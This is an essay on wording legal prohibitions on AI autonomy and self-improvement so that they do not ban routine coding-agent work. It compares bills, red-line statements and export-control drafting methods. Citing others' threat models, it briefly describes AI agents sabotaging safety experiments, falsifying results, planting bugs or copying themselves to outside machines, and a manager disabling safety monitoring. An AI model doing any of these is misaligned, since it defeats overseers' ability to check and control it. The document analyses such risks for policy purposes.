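# How to write prohibitions on AI autonomy that do not ban ordinary task decomposition

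## Why a ban on AI autonomy can catch ordinary agent work

Lawmakers, scientists and campaigners have proposed rules that would forbid AI systems to set their own goals, modify themselves or act without human control. Many of these proposals are red lines, meaning prohibitions that apply without anyone weighing harms and benefits case by case. Their supporters worry that AI may come to direct its own development faster than people can follow. Taken literally, though, the wording often describes what AI products already do routinely. When a programmer gives an AI tool a chore, the software picks dozens of intermediate goals, starts more copies of itself and changes files without anyone approving each step.

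### What an agent does

An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a task without a human prompting each one. The model itself only reads and writes text. An ordinary program carries out the commands it writes and feeds the results back as text. This lets the model open a file, find a faulty function, rewrite it, run the code, read the error message and try again.

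*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "AI agent", which makes a ban harder to draft. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The survey treats goal-directed behaviour, including the ability to form objectives, as one of five dimensions of being an agent. Under that account, a law that prohibits AI systems from forming objectives comes close to banning agents.

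An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it should carry out. Principals tend to state a goal and leave the means open. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude tested one environment setting after another, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Nobody had told Claude to reproduce the crash; it did so as a subgoal, an aim an agent adopts only because it serves an assigned task. Task decomposition is the splitting of an assigned task into such steps.

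An agent needs subgoals to do any task that takes more than one step. The model can issue only a small action at each turn, and a goal like "stop the crashes" gives it very little basis for choosing one. A subgoal like "find out whether this setting matters" helps it choose an action and gives it a result to check before it moves on.

A self-directed goal is one an agent pursues that cannot be traced to a task or permission someone gave it. If Claude had used its access to the cluster to start a research project that no one had asked for, that project would qualify. Most people who want to ban AI systems from "setting their own goals" presumably mean goals of this kind.

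"Modifying itself" is just as ambiguous, because it could refer to different parts of an agent. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and they change during training but not during ordinary use. The scaffold is the software around the model: prompts, memory files, tools, permissions and the loop that runs it. The scaffold changes constantly, and the agent often makes the changes.

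Agents also start helper agents. A helper is a temporary agent that runs an existing model in its own loop, with a piece of the task and usually its own instructions. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, agents now delegate dozens of separate tasks in this way. Helpers differ from successor models, which are new models with their own weights that an existing model helped to design, train or test.

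### The test-suite run

A software project has a test suite, which is a set of short programs that check whether the main program still behaves as it should. After an update, some of the tests fail. The developer gives a coding agent the small job of making them pass, then goes to a meeting.

The agent writes a 12-item plan, from listing the failures to rerunning the full test suite. It starts three helper agents to investigate different groups of failures. It edits nine files. Eight belong to the project, and the ninth is the agent's own instruction file, a text file that the scaffold loads at the start of every session. The agent adds a note to this file that the test database must be running before the tests start, so that the next session does not run into the same problem. Because the full suite is slow, the agent schedules a rerun for the night.

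Suppose the law contains this clause: "No AI system shall set its own goals, modify itself or act without human approval." An inspector who reads it literally goes through the log.

| What the agent did | Set its own goals | Modified itself | Acted without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote 12 plan items | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Started 3 helper agents | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Edited 8 project files | 0 | 0 | 8 |
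| Edited its own instruction file | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Scheduled the rerun | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ran the tests at night | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 1 | 14 |

The inspector counts 27 breaches in a chore that no one would think of regulating. Because the developer asked for one thing, each of the 12 plan items counts as a goal that the agent set. The edit to the instruction file counts twice, once as self-modification and once as an unapproved act. A stricter inspector would also count every file that the agent merely read and the plans that the three helpers wrote for themselves, which the table leaves out.

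A more lenient inspector could find no violations in the same log. On this reading, an AI system's "own" goals are only those that serve no assigned task, "itself" means the model's weights, and the developer's opening request approves everything done to fulfil it. These interpretations are reasonable, but the clause doesn't state any of them, so a company's lawyers could not safely advise their client to rely on them.

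This fault is overbreadth: a rule's coverage of conduct its authors did not mean to forbid.

### How much work of this kind there is

In 2026, agents are the normal way to write software at the companies the bans are aimed at, so a legislature has less reason to accept overbreadth and rely on prosecutors' judgement than it would if agents were rare. Anthropic reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude; its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. The company admits that lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, but they are a fair measure of how much work the naive clause would catch, because it applies to each edit regardless of its value.

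AI is also taking on more of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tracks, among other things, how much AI research and development AI itself performs. By August, Claude led about 26% of that work at Anthropic, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). On the scale used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI, "leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher, and none had reached the top level, where the AI runs with no human involvement.

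The 26% is less certain than it looks because it is Claude's estimate of its own share. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude investigated how each kind of task gets done, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Even if the true figure were half as large, the clause would still cover a good part of the company's research, because an agent working from a high-level prompt acts "without human approval" if the phrase is applied to each step.

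The same disclosure shows why nobody can simply comply with the clause. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions made in August. An automated monitor checks actions before agents carry them out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work, flags some 100,000 transcripts a week and sends about 50 of them to human reviewers. A person approving one decision per second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to get through that August's decisions, so human control at this scale cannot mean approving each action.

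OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern, with more visible human involvement. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had still been lower than the total time people worked. Staff set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over the preceding six months, they also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That share will probably fall. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March.

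The practice is not limited to the big laboratories. By Anthropic's count, the share of projects on the code-hosting platform GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. A clause about "AI systems" in general would apply to all projects with such activity.

### Why drafters do not simply drop the bans

The case for banning AI autonomy, even though a ban can catch so much harmless work, starts with recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human involvement. Fortune (2026) reports the fear that this cycle could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems quickly exceed people's ability to control them.

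*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, describes the danger in more concrete terms. Agents that write training data and run safety experiments could sabotage them, for example by falsifying a result or planting a bug. Agents with access to a company's computers could use them for unauthorised work, such as copying their own software to outside machines. If capabilities jump within a year, governments may learn of a new weapon-making or hacking ability too late to prepare, and a stolen or escaped model could keep improving wherever it ends up. Clymer and colleagues call their accounts of very rapid improvement speculative. Experts at a July 2025 workshop, reported in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, disagreed about how likely such scenarios are, though the report still urges preparation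 now.

The companies doing the work share the concern. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement with AI that remains aligned, meaning faithful to human intentions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". One risk Anthropic describes is that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound, becoming more frequent and harder to understand as each model shapes the next.

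If the bans are removed, existing forms of supervision may not replace them. In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) point out that oversight of nuclear power, aviation and finance has always assumed that people can understand the work, follow its pace and hold someone to account. Self-improving AI undermines each of these assumptions.

### What the same clause misses

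A clause with 27 hits on a test suite can still miss the thing it was written to catch. Suppose a research manager at an AI company orders an agent to design and train a more capable model, which will then take over the agent's job. To save time, the manager wants the new model trained with the safety monitoring switched off. The agent asks for permission at every stage, and the manager approves each request without reading it.

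The inspector returns and finds no violations. A human set the goal and approved every step. The agent did not modify itself, since its own weights and scaffold are unchanged and the new weights belong to a different model. The inspector will still find no violations when the manager gives the same order to the new model, and then to the model after that. This is recursive self-improvement in which a human approves each step without thinking about it.

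Such a failure is a gap, meaning that the rule does not cover conduct its drafters meant to forbid. The manager who clicks without reading is also plausible. Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck as output grows, and a backlog tempts people to approve work without checking it.

Better wording solves only part of the problem. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The words "or other AI systems" extend the rule to work on a successor model, but they also cover any agent that fixes a bug in someone else's chatbot, which makes the rule too broad. A manager's clicks may also still count as approval because, as Clymer and colleagues observe, "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear".

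A lenient reading of the ban can also permit too much. It allowed the test-suite run by counting the developer's opening request as approval for everything that followed. Under the same reading, the manager at the AI company would not have to click at all. An instruction on Monday to "make our models better" would cover a successor that the agent trains on Thursday night, with nobody in the building.

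## Choosing what the rule attaches to: a capability, a behaviour, an activity, a resource or a delay

The naive clause produces 27 breaches if read literally and none if read leniently, because it attaches to how independently an AI system acts. A drafter can attach the prohibition to something else. A capability rule forbids systems above some level of ability, however they use it. A behaviour rule forbids particular acts by the system, such as copying itself. An activity rule forbids a line of work, such as using AI to build better AI. A resource rule limits the inputs to that work, mainly computing power ("compute"). A delay rule allows the work after a wait.

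Politicians, scientists and the head of one AI company have between them proposed rules of all five kinds. The kind of rule determines which words the drafter must define, and some kinds don't require a definition of autonomy.

### Capability

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to ban "artificial superintelligence" permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary of their bill, defines it as an AI system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains". The definition also covers a system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who tried to develop or deploy such a system would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate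 death penalty.

On 3 September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called the bill "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out and the bill's support in Congress was unclear. The sponsors unveiled the legislation on 23 September, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

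Under the ban, the legality of the test-suite run would depend only on which model the agent runs on. If the model is below the line, the plan, the helpers and the night-time rerun are all lawful, and the inspector doesn't need to read any more of the log. If the model is above the line, the whole run is illegal, and so is any other use of that model, even asking it for a recipe.

Whether today's models count as "superintelligence" is less obvious than the word suggests, because the definition does not specify which human to compare them with. The models behind coding agents arguably qualify already if the comparison is with an average office worker, over a range of tasks that includes programming, translation and summarising reports. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and leads about a quarter of the AI research. Probably no model qualifies when compared with the best specialist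 in every field. The wording about easy modification lowers the threshold further, because a model that falls short in a chat window may match a person once a programmer gives it tools, memory files and a loop to run in.

Sanders's office has also described the target differently. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a statement from the office about systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is a higher threshold than matching it. A system exactly as good as a competent clerk would be legal under the press statement, but under the summary it could be a crime to build, and a new federal agency would supervise its destruction.

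People who think superintelligence would be uncontrollable still have good reason to attach the ban to capability. If the danger lies in what a system could do, a ban on the capability covers every way of reaching it, including ways nobody has thought of yet. The drafter doesn't need a theory of goals, and a manager can't get around the rule by clicking "approve".

Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, so they may discover that they have broken a capability rule only after they have built the forbidden model. In the manager's chain of successors, every model is lawful until one has the prohibited capability. Sanders and Casar address this problem with a second measure, a pause on "advanced AI development" until the new agency is running and has set its rules. That pause is an activity rule, and their summary does not define "advanced".

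### Behaviour

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, issued in Beijing in March 2024, is the closest match to the naive clause. It comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and the West. The statement rules out any AI system with the ability to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and extends this to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Looser versions of the clause cover improvements to any other AI system, but this wording does not, so an agent could fix a bug in someone else's chatbot without breaching it. The statement is a recommendation to governments and has no legal force.

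An inspector who applied these words to the test-suite run would find four breaches:

- Three come from the helpers. Each runs the agent's own model in a fresh loop, which looks a good deal like a copy.
- The fourth is the note in the instruction file, which makes the agent better at its job next time.

The rule does not cover the 12 plan items, because planning is neither copying nor improving, or the eight project files, because they belong to an ordinary program. The developer's opening request does not excuse the other four acts, because approval has to be explicit and the developer mentioned neither helpers nor instruction files. The developer had also gone to a meeting and gave no assistance.

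The original wording is "be able to", which widens the rule further, because a coding agent that could start a helper breaks it even if it never starts one. The same statement's red line on power-seeking avoids this problem. It forbids systems to "take actions to unduly increase" their power, so a system complies unless it takes such an action.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Its signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The campaign endorses no particular red line, but its examples include a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The word "significantly" excludes the note about the test database, but the ban still covers the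 three helpers. It now requires only human permission, not human assistance. "Capable of" has the same effect as "be able to", and the campaign explains red lines on "behaviors" as limits on what AI systems *can* do. With its deadline weeks away, the campaign reports workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty, but no agreement.

Another example on the campaign's list, the "termination principle", shows that a rule about an AI system's conduct does not need to define autonomy. It would prohibit systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control of them. The number of steps the agent took alone does not matter. The test-suite run complies if the developer can immediately stop the agent and its three helpers, including the job scheduled to start at nightfall.

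Supporters of behaviour rules can fairly reply that these sentences are for diplomats, who need something Washington and Beijing could both sign, and that experts can define the terms afterwards. The campaign explicitly takes this view. A behaviour rule also describes the event people fear. A system that copies itself onto outside machines is alarming whatever its size and whoever built it. But a company deciding whether to sell a coding agent first needs to know what counts as a copy, an improvement, the system "itself" and explicit approval, and the naive clause failed on much the same words.

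### Activity

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would forbid a process. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. It would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that "change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own". Both bans would last until the federal government has safeguards in place and a new agency gives its approval. Khanna had not introduced the bill when the report appeared on 29 September 2026, so this wording is a journalist's and the statute may read differently.

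Even as reported second-hand, the list of things a model may not change is better drafted than "modify itself". The agent in the test-suite run changed nothing on the list, because its 12 plan items are not core objectives and its instruction file is not a containment or shutdown mechanism. The words "recursively self-improve" are riskier. A strict inspector could argue that an agent does this when its notes help it write better notes, and record one breach.

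The research manager could escape this ban as easily as the naive clause, because a human approved every change and each new model has its own weights. Unless the final text counts successors as part of the "self", the ban could fail to cover the cycle it is named for. Another provision in Khanna's summary might work better. It would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and could apply to the manager, who ordered training with the safety monitoring switched off. That offence depends on what a person did, which is easier to establish than whether a machine acted alone.

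A similar bill in California, proposed by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would temporarily pause "the development of recursive self-improvement technology", according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), which reports that the package was introduced on 7 December, describes "a temporary moratorium on self-improving artificial intelligence". A pause on developing a technology restricts what AI companies work on, so the test-suite run would be allowed. A moratorium on self-improving AI instead restricts a type of system, which in plain English includes an agent that edits its own instruction file to avoid repeating a mistake.

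An activity rule can distinguish between two tasks that produce identical logs, which a behaviour rule cannot easily do. Suppose the eight project files belong either to a payroll system or to the program that trains a company's next model. In both cases, the agent writes the same kind of plan, starts the same number of helpers and schedules the same rerun. A rule about AI building AI applies only to the second case, which is the one that raises concern, and it applies before a dangerous model exists.

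At a company like Anthropic, people and AI already work together on nearly all AI research. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would therefore stop nearly all of it, including safety research, while a ban on only the fully automated cycle would stop nothing that Anthropic does now. Any rule between those extremes has to specify how much human involvement is enough, which again requires the drafter to define autonomy.

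The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence and one of the groups Khanna consulted, takes a different approach in its draft treaty. The draft defines restricted research by its subject, as work on making AI more capable, whether a person or a machine does it. This avoids the argument about autonomy but has a considerable drawback, because the ban also covers a professor working out ideas on a whiteboard.

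### Resource

MIRI's draft treaty also limits the compute that anyone may use to train a model. A ceiling like this is about the easiest AI rule to state. An inspector can estimate the compute, measured in arithmetic operations, from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. The test-suite run involves no training, so it cannot break the rule, however many helpers the agent starts.

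State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, introduced the most developed proposal in an American legislature, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is among its sponsors. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a cap on "the share of computing power devoted to" recursive self-improvement. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them. They would have to publish monthly reports on their use of compute, which independent evaluators would check. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the legislature has yet to consider the bill, and the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

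Accounts of the bill differ on when the cap would apply. The San Francisco Focal's first article describes a standing cap that the Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust every quarter. The paper's report a day later describes an emergency power that the office could use after findings that AI is advancing at a dangerous pace. Data Governance Signal also reports that the office's powers would depend on regulatory findings, and adds that the office would first have to review less burdensome options. The difference is large for companies because a standing cap would bind them from the start, while an emergency power might never be used.

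On either account, the developer with the failing tests is unaffected, because the developer does not run one of the five laboratories and the agent is not building a model. The company that supplies the model would count the run as compute spent on serving customers, one of the categories in the monthly reports.

A cap set as a share of a laboratory's chips rises as the laboratory buys more, while a ceiling like MIRI's stays fixed. Under a 20% cap, a laboratory with 100,000 chips may use 20,000 of them to work on self-improvement. If it has 300,000 chips the next year, it may use 60,000, although nobody has changed the rule. The office could compensate by lowering the percentage each quarter, which is perhaps why Becker wants it to have that power.

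A company under a share cap still has to decide which jobs count as recursive self-improvement before it can calculate their share of its compute. An agent's repair of a training program's test suite, for example, could be classed as self-improvement or maintenance, and a company close to its cap will tend to call it maintenance. To challenge that, evaluators would need the same definition that an activity rule needs. Misclassifying a job matters less under a cap, though, because it changes a percentage slightly, whereas under an activity ban it is an offence.

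Sanders has a blunter resource bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The U.S. Senate's *AI Data Center Moratorium* text begins its definition of a data center with buildings, equipment and "stationary items, such as server racks", so the ban clearly does not cover a 12-item plan. But the bill would leave existing data centers alone, so the manager could keep training successors in them.

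The weakness of all resource rules is that the resource, in this case compute, is only a proxy for what people fear. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and if AI systems are finding those algorithms, a fixed compute ceiling will permit more capable models every year. Conversely, a large training run for a narrow scientific purpose may exceed the ceiling without threatening anyone. The case for accepting such a crude measure is that chips are physical objects that companies buy, house and power, and an inspector can count them without deciding what an agent was trying to do.

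### Delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei is an interested party, since Anthropic would be subject to the rule along with its competitors. Becker's bill contains a similar measure. According to The San Francisco Focal, companies would have to wait "before using new models internally to train others", and the emergency services office would adjust the length of the wait each quarter.

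A delay slows fast development by a larger factor than slow development. If a laboratory needs *B* days to build a model once its predecessor starts helping, and the law adds a wait of *W* days, each round takes *B* + *W* days, or 1 + *W*/*B* times as long as before. With a 90-day wait, a laboratory that needs 120 days per model slows to 210 days, a factor of 1.75. If AI help cuts the building time to 10 days, each round takes 100 days, a factor of ten. However good the models become, only about four rounds fit into a year. This appeals to anyone who fears an intelligence explosion, because the rule burdens developers little if the explosion never comes.

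The real slowdown would be smaller than calculated, because work can continue during the wait with the previous model's help. The wait does prevent each new model from going straight to work on its own replacement, and it gives testers two or three months to find out what the new model does.

The test-suite run would be legal under Amodei's proposal and under the narrower description of Becker's bill, since the agent is not helping to build a model. Under the broader description, in the later Focal report, the office could "delay the internal deployment of new frontier models", which covers any use inside the company. During such a delay, an employee who wanted to use the new model to fix a broken payroll program would have to wait along with the researchers.

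Neither version requires anyone to measure autonomy. A model that "helps" build the next one triggers Amodei's wait whether it ran the whole project or wrote a few functions under close supervision, and the manager's approvals make no difference. The phrase "much stronger" is open to dispute. Ten upgrades of 5% each compound to a 63% gain, and if none counts as much stronger than the one before, a company could make them all without waiting. A drafter would have to compare each new model with the last one that was subject to the wait. Even then, after 90 days the manager may do everything the naive clause was meant to stop, unless some other rule forbids it.

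### A bill that only measures

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House by Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would not prohibit any self-improving AI. Under its August text, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, could agree to test a developer's frontier model before release only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far AI had helped to build the model. That information could include figures the company already keeps and an estimate of how much AI was used this way "without human review", with an explanation of how the estimate was made. The tests would have to cover the model's ability to do AI research on its own.

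"Without human review" is about as vague as the naive clause's "without human approval". But vagueness does less harm in a reporting duty, where it makes a number unreliable, than in a prohibition, where nobody can be sure of avoiding an offence. The requirement to describe the method also helps, because companies that count differently will have to show that they do. The test-suite run would not break any rule, though it would add a tiny amount to the estimate if the project were a laboratory's training code.

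In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides's office argues that the government has no reliable way to see how fast AI is taking over AI research. This is a reasonable concern, and the stricter bills depend on that information. California's emergency services office, for example, could hardly adjust a cap every quarter without such figures. But the disclosure duty in Whitesides's bill applies only to developers who sign a testing agreement, and signing is voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide could decline.

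### Which choices avoid defining autonomy

These options are easy to combine. Becker's bill has a cap, a delay and a reporting duty, and Sanders and Casar add a pause on development to their ban on a capability. A drafter who wants to leave ordinary agents alone can rely mostly on a fixed compute ceiling and a delay, neither of which requires a definition of autonomy. Those two measures limit how fast AI improves but do little to stop an existing agent from copying itself to an outside machine. Only a rule about behaviour addresses that directly, so a drafter who wants to forbid it has to write the harder definitions.

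| Option | Breaches in the test-suite run | Does the drafter have to define autonomy? | What the drafter gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ban (Sanders–Casar) | None, or the entire run | No, but "human" performance needs a definition | Control over anything below the line |
| Ban on self-copying and self-improvement (Beijing statement, Global Call example) | 4 under the Beijing wording, 3 under the Global Call's | Yes | Legal certainty for ordinary agents |
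| Ban on self-improvement work (Khanna, McNerney) | 0, or 1 on a strict reading | Yes, once people and AI share the work | A clear edge between research with AI and research by AI |
| Ban on research by subject (MIRI) | 0 | No | Human researchers' freedom to work on the same subjects |
| Cap on a share of compute (Becker) | 0 | In part, to decide which jobs count | A limit on the total, which grows with the company |
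| Fixed compute ceiling (MIRI) | 0 | No | Control over gains from better algorithms |
| Delay (Amodei, Becker) | 0, if the wait covers only work on new models | No, but "much stronger" needs a definition | Any lasting prohibition |
| Monitoring (Whitesides–Harrigan) | 0 | Only roughly, for an estimate | Any prohibition at all |

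## How export control separates dangerous goods from ordinary ones

Export officials have worked for decades on a problem much like banning AI self-copying without banning helper agents. The same ball bearing can go into a missile or a washing machine. Officials call goods with both civil and military uses "dual-use". A government that wants to keep such goods from hostile armies has to describe them in words that a shipping clerk can apply. The description has to cover missile parts without making a washing-machine factory seek a licence to export screws.

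In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes most of these descriptions. Its Commerce Control List gives each entry a code, such as 2A226 for a type of valve. The State Department keeps a separate list for weapons and other military goods. Products that the Commerce rules cover but no entry describes are labelled EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations, and can usually be exported without a licence. The seller of a listed product may need a licence, depending on the product, the destination and the buyer, but the listing itself does not ban export.

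### Catch and release

Many entries cover a product and every part "specially designed" for it, because a product such as a fighter jet has too many parts to list. BIS's *Part 772*, the regulations' chapter of definitions, gives the example of entry 9A610.x, which covers parts "specially designed" for military aircraft without listing them. How much such an entry covers depends on what "specially designed" means.

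For a long time, the definition covered too much. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2013), the old definition included simple parts, parts with many uses, obsolete military items and items whose intended purpose was in dispute. Gibson Dunn (2013), another law firm, adds that even an insignificant part counted as a defence item if someone had modified it in any way for a defence product. On that reading, a bolt shortened by a millimetre to fit a fighter jet was a defence item.

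BIS replaced the definition through *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), a rule issued in April that took effect in October. Lawyers call the new method "catch and release". Paragraph (a) is deliberately far too broad, and each item in paragraph (b) is a release clause, a provision that excludes listed ordinary cases from a broad definition.

### One ball bearing, step by step

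Suppose a manufacturer developed a ball bearing ten years ago only for the fuel pump of a military aircraft, and a washing-machine company now buys the same bearing. The bearing is not listed by name, so the exporter has to work out whether it is "specially designed" for the aircraft under 9A610.x.

Paragraph (a) catches an item that meets either of two tests. The first, (a)(1), covers anything whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or functions that an entry describes. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener and entry 1A007, which covers devices specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. An opener sends a coded signal that makes another device act, so someone could connect it to a bomb, but it falls outside the entry because its range is short and its coding is cruder than a device for setting off explosives usually needs.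 A transmitter with a longer range, advanced coding and signals specific to blasting caps would fall inside.

For a part under a catch-all entry such as 9A610.x, BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) advise the exporter to save time by going straight to paragraph (a)(2), which covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" a product on either government list. That includes the bearing and every washer and length of wire in the aircraft. The exporter then checks the six releases in paragraph (b), only one of which needs to apply.

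- (b)(1) frees a part if the government has already ruled that it is EAR99 or belongs in an entry that does not use the phrase "specially designed". Nobody has asked for a ruling on this bearing, so it stays caught.
- (b)(2) frees fasteners, washers, spacers, insulators, grommets, bushings, springs, wire and solder, whatever their purpose or material. A bolt leaves here. So does a bushing, a plain sleeve that does a bearing's job without the balls. The list does not include ball bearings, and BIS accepts no argument that an unlisted part is just as trivial.
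- (b)(3) frees a part that matches one in an ordinary product that has reached production. "Ordinary" means that no entry specifically lists the product, or that BIS controls it only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest kind of control. The washing machine qualifies and contains the identical bearing, so the bearing goes free. Its military origin no longer matters.
- (b)(4) frees a part whose developer knew from the start that it would go into both listed and ordinary products. This developer had only the aircraft in mind, so the release does not apply.
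- (b)(5) frees a general-purpose part, which its developer did not intend for any particular product or type of product. It fails for the same reason.
- (b)(6) frees a part that its developer meant only for ordinary products. It would help a washing-machine bearing that an air force later bought, but not this one.

The bearing is therefore released only because of the washing machine. Without it, none of the six releases would apply and the bearing would fall under 9A610.x, even though the bearing itself would be the same.

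To match under (b)(3), the two parts must have the same function and performance, but their shape may differ if the maker changed it solely to make the part fit. In BIS's example, a fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft still matches if the maker reshapes it to fit a space in a military aircraft, but not if the maker also changes something else, such as the fuel flow.

The last three releases depend on what the developer intended, which is easy to lie about years later. BIS therefore allows an exporter to use them only with documents from the time of development, such as design concepts, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. Deliberate ignorance doesn't help. The parallel definition for arms exports, in FindLaw's *§ 22.120.41 Specially designed*, counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and lets officials infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance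 of facts".

BIS says it avoided the word "insignificant" in the releases because it is subjective, and instead named parts such as screws and bolts. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, by contrast, refers to systems "significantly improving themselves". BIS's method has some odd results, since it releases bushings but may still control ball bearings. Even so, a clerk can look up a bushing in the list, while two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a part is significant.

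### Numbers, know-how, shops and customers

When a physical property separates the dangerous product from the ordinary one, an entry can state that property. Entry 2A226 covers a valve only if it has a nominal size of at least 5 mm, a bellows seal, and a body or lining made wholly of aluminium, aluminium alloy, nickel or an alloy with more than 60% nickel. An exporter can check these conditions with a ruler and a materials certificate, without guessing what the customer wants. The drawback is that the entry excludes a 4.9 mm valve, even one that would serve a weapons programme well.

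The list also covers know-how, which is easier to control too broadly because much of what a military aircraft engineer knows applies equally to airliners. The regulations therefore control only technology "required" for a listed product, meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for the product's controlled performance or characteristics. Entry 9E610 applies this test to technology for military aircraft parts. Similarly, a factory that makes both the valves listed in 2A226 and plain steel valves casts them in much the same way, so its casting methods are not "required" for the listed valves, but its method for lining a valve with nickel alloy probably is.

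Encryption was harder to classify because the same mathematics protects military networks and grocery orders. The Cryptography Note, often called the mass-market note, removes a product from the strict encryption entries if the public can buy it from stock without restriction, users cannot easily change its cryptography, and they can install it without substantial help from the supplier. A messaging app can pass even if its encryption is as strong as an army's, because these conditions do not depend on the strength of the encryption.

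Other controls depend on what the exporter knows about the customer. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced AI chips when the exporter has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies based in Macau or in countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China, and took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It contains a release for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. A drafter who borrows from the rule should check its terms, because under an executive order it uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of any kind, while the Sanders–Casar bill uses "artificial superintelligence" much more narrowly.

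An exporter who still cannot tell whether a part is "specially designed" can ask for an official classification. If the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all agree that the part does not warrant control, BIS issues a ruling that releases it under (b)(1). The bearing's manufacturer could have applied for one before the washing-machine company came along. The procedure lets the government release harmless parts that the drafters did not foresee, although any one of the three departments can block it.

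### A control on model weights

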